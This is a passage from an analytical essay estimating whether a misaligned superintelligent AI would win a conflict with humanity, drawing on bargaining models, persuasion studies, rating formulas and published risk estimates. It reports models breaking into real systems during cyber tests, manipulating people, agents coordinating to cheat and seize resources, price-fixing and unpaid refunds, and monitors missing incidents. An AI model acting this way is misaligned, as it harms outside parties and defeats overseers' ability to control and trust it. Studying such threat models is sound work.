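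Dependence could have the same result. Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge of their scientists because they controlled everything the scientists needed. They would have had less control if the scientists had also run the factories, written the orders and checked one another's work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this ordinary business. It probably is, so dependence can grow without anyone deciding to hand over control.

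Where interests do conflict, both sides may still prefer a deal to a fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard model from the study of war. Two sides want the same resources, which we can count as 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability $p$, but the war destroys a fraction $d$ of the resources. On average, fighting gives the AI $p(1-d)$ and humanity $(1-p)(1-d)$. Both sides do at least as well from a deal if the AI's share $s$ satisfies

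$$p(1-d) \le s \le 1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

The distance between these limits is exactly $d$, whatever $p$ is. So if both sides agree about the odds and trust each other to keep the deal, there is always a deal they prefer to war. But the deal gets worse for humanity as the AI gets stronger:

| AI's chance of winning | Resources that war would destroy | Share humanity could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|
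| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 1% | About 1–2% |

In the last row, the AI has little to gain from a deal because it would lose so little in a war. Goldstein is concerned with AI of roughly human power. He says the model isn't meant for systems dramatically stronger than people, just as nobody uses it to explain why humans step on anthills. The calculation treats defeat as the loss of property. If people thought defeat meant death, they would accept an even smaller share to avoid it.

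Goldstein expects bargaining to fail quite often. One reason is that the sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks its chance is $p_A$ and people think it is $p_H$. A deal is possible only if

$$p_A - p_H \le \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

If war would destroy 20% of the resources, the two sides can reach a deal only if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 25 percentage points above people's estimate. An AI that put its chance at 90% would want at least 72% of the resources, while people who put it at 50% would offer at most 60%. Large disagreements are plausible because nobody has fought such a war, scores on AI tests don't convert into chances of victory, and both sides may bluff. Goldstein also thinks people would be overconfident, and some might refuse to believe there was anyone to bargain with.

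Bargaining also fails when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose people have an 80% chance of beating an AI this year but only 20% next year. Each year's resources are worth 1, a war now would destroy a tenth of both years' resources, and the winner would keep the rest. Fighting now is worth $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 1.44$ to humanity. If people keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.72 from a war, so people could keep at most 0.28, for a total of 1.28. They would do better to fight now, even if the AI offered them everything this year.

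The AI would have a strong motive to hide how fast it was improving, since people who knew might attack while they were still stronger. It also couldn't easily promise to stay weak. Some deals, such as an agreement to keep an off switch or to limit how much an AI may improve itself, would themselves change the balance of power. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI, measuring its abilities better, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they would lose valuable trade if they fought. But trade would also give a growing AI more resources to use if it later decided to fight.

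### Can AI systems change people's minds?

Persuasion could bring an AI allies, money and access without fighting, and researchers have measured how well present systems do it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies comparing messages written by AI with messages written by people. It reports the difference as Hedges' $g$, the gap between the two groups' average results divided by how much individuals usually vary. The combined estimate was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

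A difference of 0.02 is tiny. A randomly chosen reader of an AI's message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of a human's about 50.6% of the time, and only 52.6% at the top of the interval. But about three quarters of the variation between the studies seems to reflect real differences rather than chance, so AI may be clearly better in some settings and worse in others.

Live conversation seems to be one of the settings where AI persuades better than people do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to steer them toward a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer about 68% of the time, compared with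 60% for the human persuaders. When the suggested answer was wrong, Claude succeeded about 46% of the time and the humans about 35%.

The quiz takers wanted to be right, so whenever Claude persuaded one of them to give a wrong answer, it succeeded against that person's interests. That is closer to the claim than most evidence about AI persuasion. But they were answering quiz questions and had no particular reason to distrust their partner. Claude's advantage also shrank over repeated exchanges, and a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, found an advantage only in persuading people of wrong answers. Persuading a guard to open a door, when the guard's employer has warned against exactly that, is much harder. Newer models may be better at it, and an AI with a billion users wouldn't need to convince most of them.

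### Models that run shops

Running a business means getting what you want from suppliers and customers who want something else, so it is a small test of power as well as skill. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, and it lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold them metal cubes below cost.

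Late in 2025 an improved version ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a second model as its boss. Reporters set out to outwit it and easily succeeded. They persuaded it to give away nearly everything, partly by showing it forged documents that suspended the boss's authority, and the business lost more than $1,000.

Models have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026, although Andon Labs had estimated that a good player could make about $63,000. The model also agreed with simulated rivals to fix prices, and promised refunds that it didn't pay. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Fable 5, found reasons to fix prices in another business test after calling the practice unethical.

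The newsroom trial is better evidence about opposition than the simulations, because its reporters were real and could invent new tricks. But it tested a model from 2025, and a weak system's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail, as with Stockfish's defeats at queen odds. The simulations show that models can now pursue a goal through thousands of decisions, which the model that ran the shop in 2025 did badly.

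### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected, and they searched the internet for the information.

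Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed everything around them was simulated. After a closer look, it decided that they had tended to explain away contrary evidence and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped as soon as it accepted that the systems were real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the incident, it usually carried on with the attack, so it may have stopped by luck.

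These models got past security measures that outsiders had set up. In that sense they prevailed over people who would have opposed them. But those people didn't know they were in a contest and didn't try to respond, so the incidents don't show what would happen against defenders who fought back. The models also kept to their assigned task. Each worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done and no sign of other goals. An AI seeking a takeover would need to do much more.

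The time people took to notice is more worrying. One incident happened in January 2026, and although the model made no effort to conceal it, an earlier search missed it and Anthropic found it only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. Being able to switch an AI off doesn't help its opponents much during months when they don't know what it has done.

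The incidents also test Kraus's suggestion that cheap AI models could act as guards. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in the company's tests. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident, because the model had mistakenly concluded that nothing real was at stake and its reasoning unintentionally misled the monitor too.

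In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case from a cybersecurity test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe the model as "socially engineering humans", which means manipulating people to get access or information. Manipulating people is closer to prevailing over them than breaking into an unattended computer is, but these people weren't expecting an AI to try it.

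Yudkowsky and colleagues also describe events at OpenAI in which, unlike in Anthropic's incidents, many agents worked together. They write that agents began breaking loose inside the company in May 2026 and started hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access. Dwarkesh Patel compared these groups to a series of secret "civilizations" that began, were wiped out and began again over the summer.

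That makes Karnofsky's assumption about cooperation between copies more plausible than it was in 2022. But the agents were far from secure, because although they could get things that OpenAI hadn't meant them to have, they couldn't make sure that they kept running. An AI that lost its servers would need a refuge, as Cortés had in Tlaxcala, and these groups evidently didn't have one.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

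METR tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Misalignment means goals or behaviour contrary to what people intend. Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

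METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training in good behaviour (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

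The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR's judgement fits the incidents. The models could break into systems and cause real harm, but no one has shown that they could turn this into lasting control against people who were trying to stop them. How much capability a takeover requires depends partly on people's defences, so if these stay the same while the models improve, this reason for thinking the risk is low will get weaker.

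The models may be improving quickly because they now help with AI research. In November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Later that month Paul Christiano, whose scepticism about takeover from a small base Kokotajlo had tried to answer in 2020, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

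## Turning the evidence into a probability

Christiano's warning of a possible takeover within a year combines guesses about how fast AI will improve, what goals it will have, and whether it would win. Only the last is about the claim. The Elo formula can turn that guess into a number, but nobody has measured the inputs for a conflict with an AI. The next three subsections therefore use illustrative inputs, only to show how the calculation behaves.

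### Skill gap minus handicap

The formula for odds games carries over directly. If $G$ is the AI's lead in skill and $h$ its handicap, both in rating points, its chance of winning (ignoring draws) is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(G-h)/400}}.$$

A net lead $G-h$ of about 380 points gives 90%, and about 800 points gives 99%. The table varies the handicap and keeps the skill gap at 2,000 points, somewhat less than the gap between titotal and Stockfish.

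| Handicap | Net lead | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 800 | 99% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 91% |
| 1,800 | 200 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 2,200 | −200 | 24% |
| 2,400 | −400 | 9% |
| 2,800 | −800 | 1% |

Two people can agree exactly on how clever the AI would be and still put its chances of getting what it wants at 91% and 9%, because one thinks its handicap is 50% larger than the other does.

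Errors of this size happen even in chess, where people can count games. Playing without a rook lowered Stockfish's effective rating by about 1,770 points against titotal, but lowered the Leela program's by only about 1,000 in Jerusalem. Using the first figure where the second applies would turn a net lead of 380 points into a deficit of 390, and a 90% chance into 10%. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human who starts with 45 minutes instead of 90 has to be about 100 points stronger for the match to be fair. Outside chess, nobody knows how many rating points an advantage such as an army or an off switch is worth.

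A best guess about the handicap can therefore give a misleading probability. Someone who expects a net lead of 800 points might report 99%. But if the true lead is equally likely to be 0, 800 or 1,600, the right figure is the average of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, which is 83%. A lead of 1,600 adds almost nothing because the chance was already close to 100%, while a lead of 0 lowers it to 50%. Similarly, someone who expects a deficit of 800 points might report 1%, but with the same uncertainty the average is 17%.

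The AI's handicap can also change before the contest starts. The AI could reduce it by renting computers and recruiting human allies, as Karnofsky describes, or people could increase it by setting tighter limits on what the AI can reach. Carlsmith expects future defenders to have much better tools than people had in 2021, including help from other AI systems.

### If no winning line exists

With enough skill, the formula brings the AI's chance as close to 100% as we like. That can't be right for every starting position, since no amount of skill lets a bare king give checkmate. Let $q$ be the probability that the AI's position contains no route to what it wants. Then

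$$P = (1-q)\,\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(G-h)/400}},$$

which can't exceed $1-q$, however large the skill gap.

| Net lead if a route exists | $q = 0$ | $q = 10\%$ | $q = 30\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| 380 | 90% | 81% | 63% |
| 800 | 99% | 89% | 69% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 70% |

Once the net lead passes about 800 points, extra skill makes hardly any difference, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about $q$. Anyone who is 99% sure that the AI would win has to put $q$ below 1%. Evidence that the AI would think thousands of times faster than people does little to justify such a low value, and it is less useful than evidence about what laboratories, factories and computer security would allow.

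Carlsmith argues that people can't foresee all the strategies a very capable system might find, so they shouldn't be too confident in ruling any out. He also cautions that an AI that is better than humans isn't "arbitrarily capable", and that we shouldn't assume it would have every ability that physics permits.

The value of $q$ also depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI may have many ways to stay switched on for another month but no way to take over. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats the full disempowerment of humanity as a separate premise in the argument for catastrophe. It notes that critics can challenge this premise by distinguishing kinds of disempowerment and asking whether the worst kinds would happen.

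It is also possible that people would have no way to stop the AI, perhaps because it already ran everything they would need to fight it. If that has probability $r$, the AI's chance of getting what it wants is at least $r$. With $q$ and $r$ both at 20%, that chance stays between 20% and 80% whatever the rating gap. To be nearly certain of either outcome, one would need an argument that rules out one of these possibilities.

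### More than one attempt

As in the earlier example of 50 attempts at 5% each, repetition can make success likely even when each attempt will probably fail. With five independent attempts at 20% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%.$$

This calculation assumes that nothing changes after a failure, and the answer moves a long way when we drop that assumption.

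| Assumption about the five attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, 20% each | 67% |
| The AI learns, so the chance rises by 5 points each time, from 20% to 40% | 84% |
| Defenders learn, so each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 34% |
| Each failure has an even chance of ending the contest | 33% |
| Defenders learn, and each failure may also end the contest | 25% |
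| Even chance that no attempt can ever work; otherwise 40% each | 46% |

The first attempt has a 20% chance of success in every row. In the last row, every attempt depends on whether the AI has any way to win. If it has none, trying again can't help. Five failures in that row would be good evidence that the AI had no way to win.

Carlsmith thinks people may well see and contain a series of increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. After a frightening incident, companies might recall products and governments might ban some kinds of AI system. He mentions nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the US to use much less nuclear power than they otherwise would have.

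He also explains why this might not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it. If AI improves very quickly, people will have less time to learn from each failure. And if the AI waited for a good chance, as Karnofsky expects, there might be few early failures to learn from.

Stopping one AI may not end the contest either. Carlsmith counts the power gained by all misaligned systems together, so no single system has to win. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have lost control of their future to humans even though no one person or government rules the world.

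### Estimates of this step

Carlsmith's report gives the best-known separate estimate of whether AI systems that seek power would get it. He divides his argument into six steps, estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. He gives a 40% probability to the fifth step, that the systems' power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity by 2070.

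Good Judgment later had superforecasters review the report and estimate the same steps. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their answers. Carlsmith gives their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
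| People can build capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
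| Overall | About 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous systems, but far less likely that those systems would win. Replacing his 40% chance of the systems winning with their 5%, and keeping his other figures, would reduce his overall estimate from about 5% to 0.6%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each step. If only the fifth step had changed, it would have had to rise to at least 78%. He became somewhat less confident in his own view after seeing the superforecasters' numbers, but didn't move far toward them. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record for questions about events decades away.

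Other reviewers of the report disagreed even more widely. Eleven gave a separate figure for the fifth step, with a median of 50%. Kokotajlo gave 95%, the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.5%, and one anonymous reviewer gave far below 1%. They had all read the same report, so the spread is a reason not to treat anyone's figure as a measurement.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about how far a trillion dollars of damage is from a takeover. Carlsmith compares that much damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which would be terrible but would leave governments in charge. Soares, who also reviewed the report, thinks only a narrow range of ability would let an AI do this much harm while leaving people able to correct the problem. If he is right, an AI that reached the fourth step would usually reach the fifth.

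Carlsmith's 40% is the probability of a slightly different claim from the one judged here. His systems have to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or strategy, whereas a superintelligence would be better at nearly everything. This difference and his 2070 deadline make his figure too low for our claim. But he also assumes that the systems have already done enormous damage despite any opposition, which should make his figure higher than it would be for an AI that had just started.

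### Near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the first explicit premise of their book is that a superintelligence "would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to". They think the winner is easy to predict, so they mean that a superintelligence would almost certainly succeed if it tried.

Their numbers cover more than this step. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares put 95% on the whole sequence from the release of misaligned systems to existential catastrophe. A sequence can't be more probable than any of its steps, so his probability of takeover, given the earlier steps, must be at least 95%.

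According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that could happen only through a takeover, Yudkowsky must be at least 99.5% sure that the AI would win. In the rating model, that requires a net lead of about 920 points even if $q$ is zero, and no lead is enough if $q$ is above 0.5%. Chess between equal sides can make such a lead seem plausible, but it isn't evidence that $q$ is so small, because both players start from a position in which people know how to win.

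### Why overall estimates of doom don't answer the question

People often quote p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Two people can both give 10% but disagree about whether a much smarter agent would get what it wants. One may think that a hostile AI would certainly win but has only a 10% chance of ever existing. The other may be sure that somebody will build one but give it only a 10% chance of winning.

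*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes the product out:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over, $p_3$ the chance that it is badly aligned, and $p_4$ the chance that, if well aligned, it still doesn't let people correct it. Even $p_2$ isn't the probability of the claim, because it includes takeovers by a well-aligned AI, which people might not oppose.

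No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separately estimated the chance that a hostile AI would win. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a May and June 2026 survey about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. The question includes disasters that people cause with AI and excludes takeovers that kill few people, so these estimates could be higher or lower than the chance of a takeover.

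Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to the Fox Business article *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. His estimate also depends on several questions, including how soon superintelligence arrives and whether anyone learns to align it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against combining AI systems with bad goals, harmful human use, failures within organisations and competition in "one universal risk equation". These risks can have different causes and need different safeguards. The paper also argues that advanced intelligence and severe disruption do not by themselves explain how a permanent outcome would come about. This is a good reason to estimate the probability of the takeover step separately.

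Dividing an event into more steps tends to make it look less likely. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and people are often reluctant to put any one step much above 80%. But an AI that had already stolen its own weights, hidden a copy and hired human helpers would have shown a lot of ability, so its chance at the next step should be well above 80%. A list of steps also describes only one route, and the AI might succeed by another.

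The superforecasters' answers show how much the form of the question can matter. Multiplying their medians for the six steps gives about 0.2%, but when asked about all six together they gave 1%. Medians needn't multiply exactly, but a fivefold difference is large. Carlsmith tried to guard against this problem by rewriting his argument with three steps instead of six. His overall answer was still about 5%, but he gave 20% to the last step, which now ran from the existence of tempting but misaligned systems to catastrophe. A figure for "the takeover step" is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear where the step begins.

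### Common errors

- *Counting one analogy twice.* Yudkowsky's child against Stockfish and Miles's amateur against a grandmaster are both evidence that skill decides chess between equal sides. Suppose that this evidence deserves to multiply the odds by five. Starting from even odds, it raises the probability to 83%, but someone who counts both examples gets 96%. The error shows when we can delete one of the examples without losing any information.

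- *Treating a definition as evidence.* *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will have a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as enough of a technological lead "to achieve complete world domination". An AI with that advantage wins by definition, so the evidence has to show that intelligence would provide it. A good sign of this error is that no war, game or experiment could have changed the conclusion. Carlsmith avoids it by using "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning and learning, and not better at achieving objectives.

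- *Choosing only victories.* The writer names several conquerors but gives no rule for including them and no number of attempts. Without that number, the reader can't tell whether the victories are strong evidence or practically worthless.

- *Reading a lower bound as a forecast.* The evidence is that something happened once, and the conclusion is that it will happen. Look for a "could" that turns into a "would". Cortés's success shows that a winning line existed in Mexico in 1521, so $q$ was not 100% there. It doesn't give the net lead of an AI, or the value of $q$ for an AI whose opponents own its computers.

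- *Reading one failure as a ceiling.* The evidence is about a particular system on a particular date, and the conclusion is about what AI can ever do. In the rating model, this means mistaking a large handicap for a high $q$. People could easily have made this mistake about titotal's wins at queen odds before anyone had built a program for the handicap.
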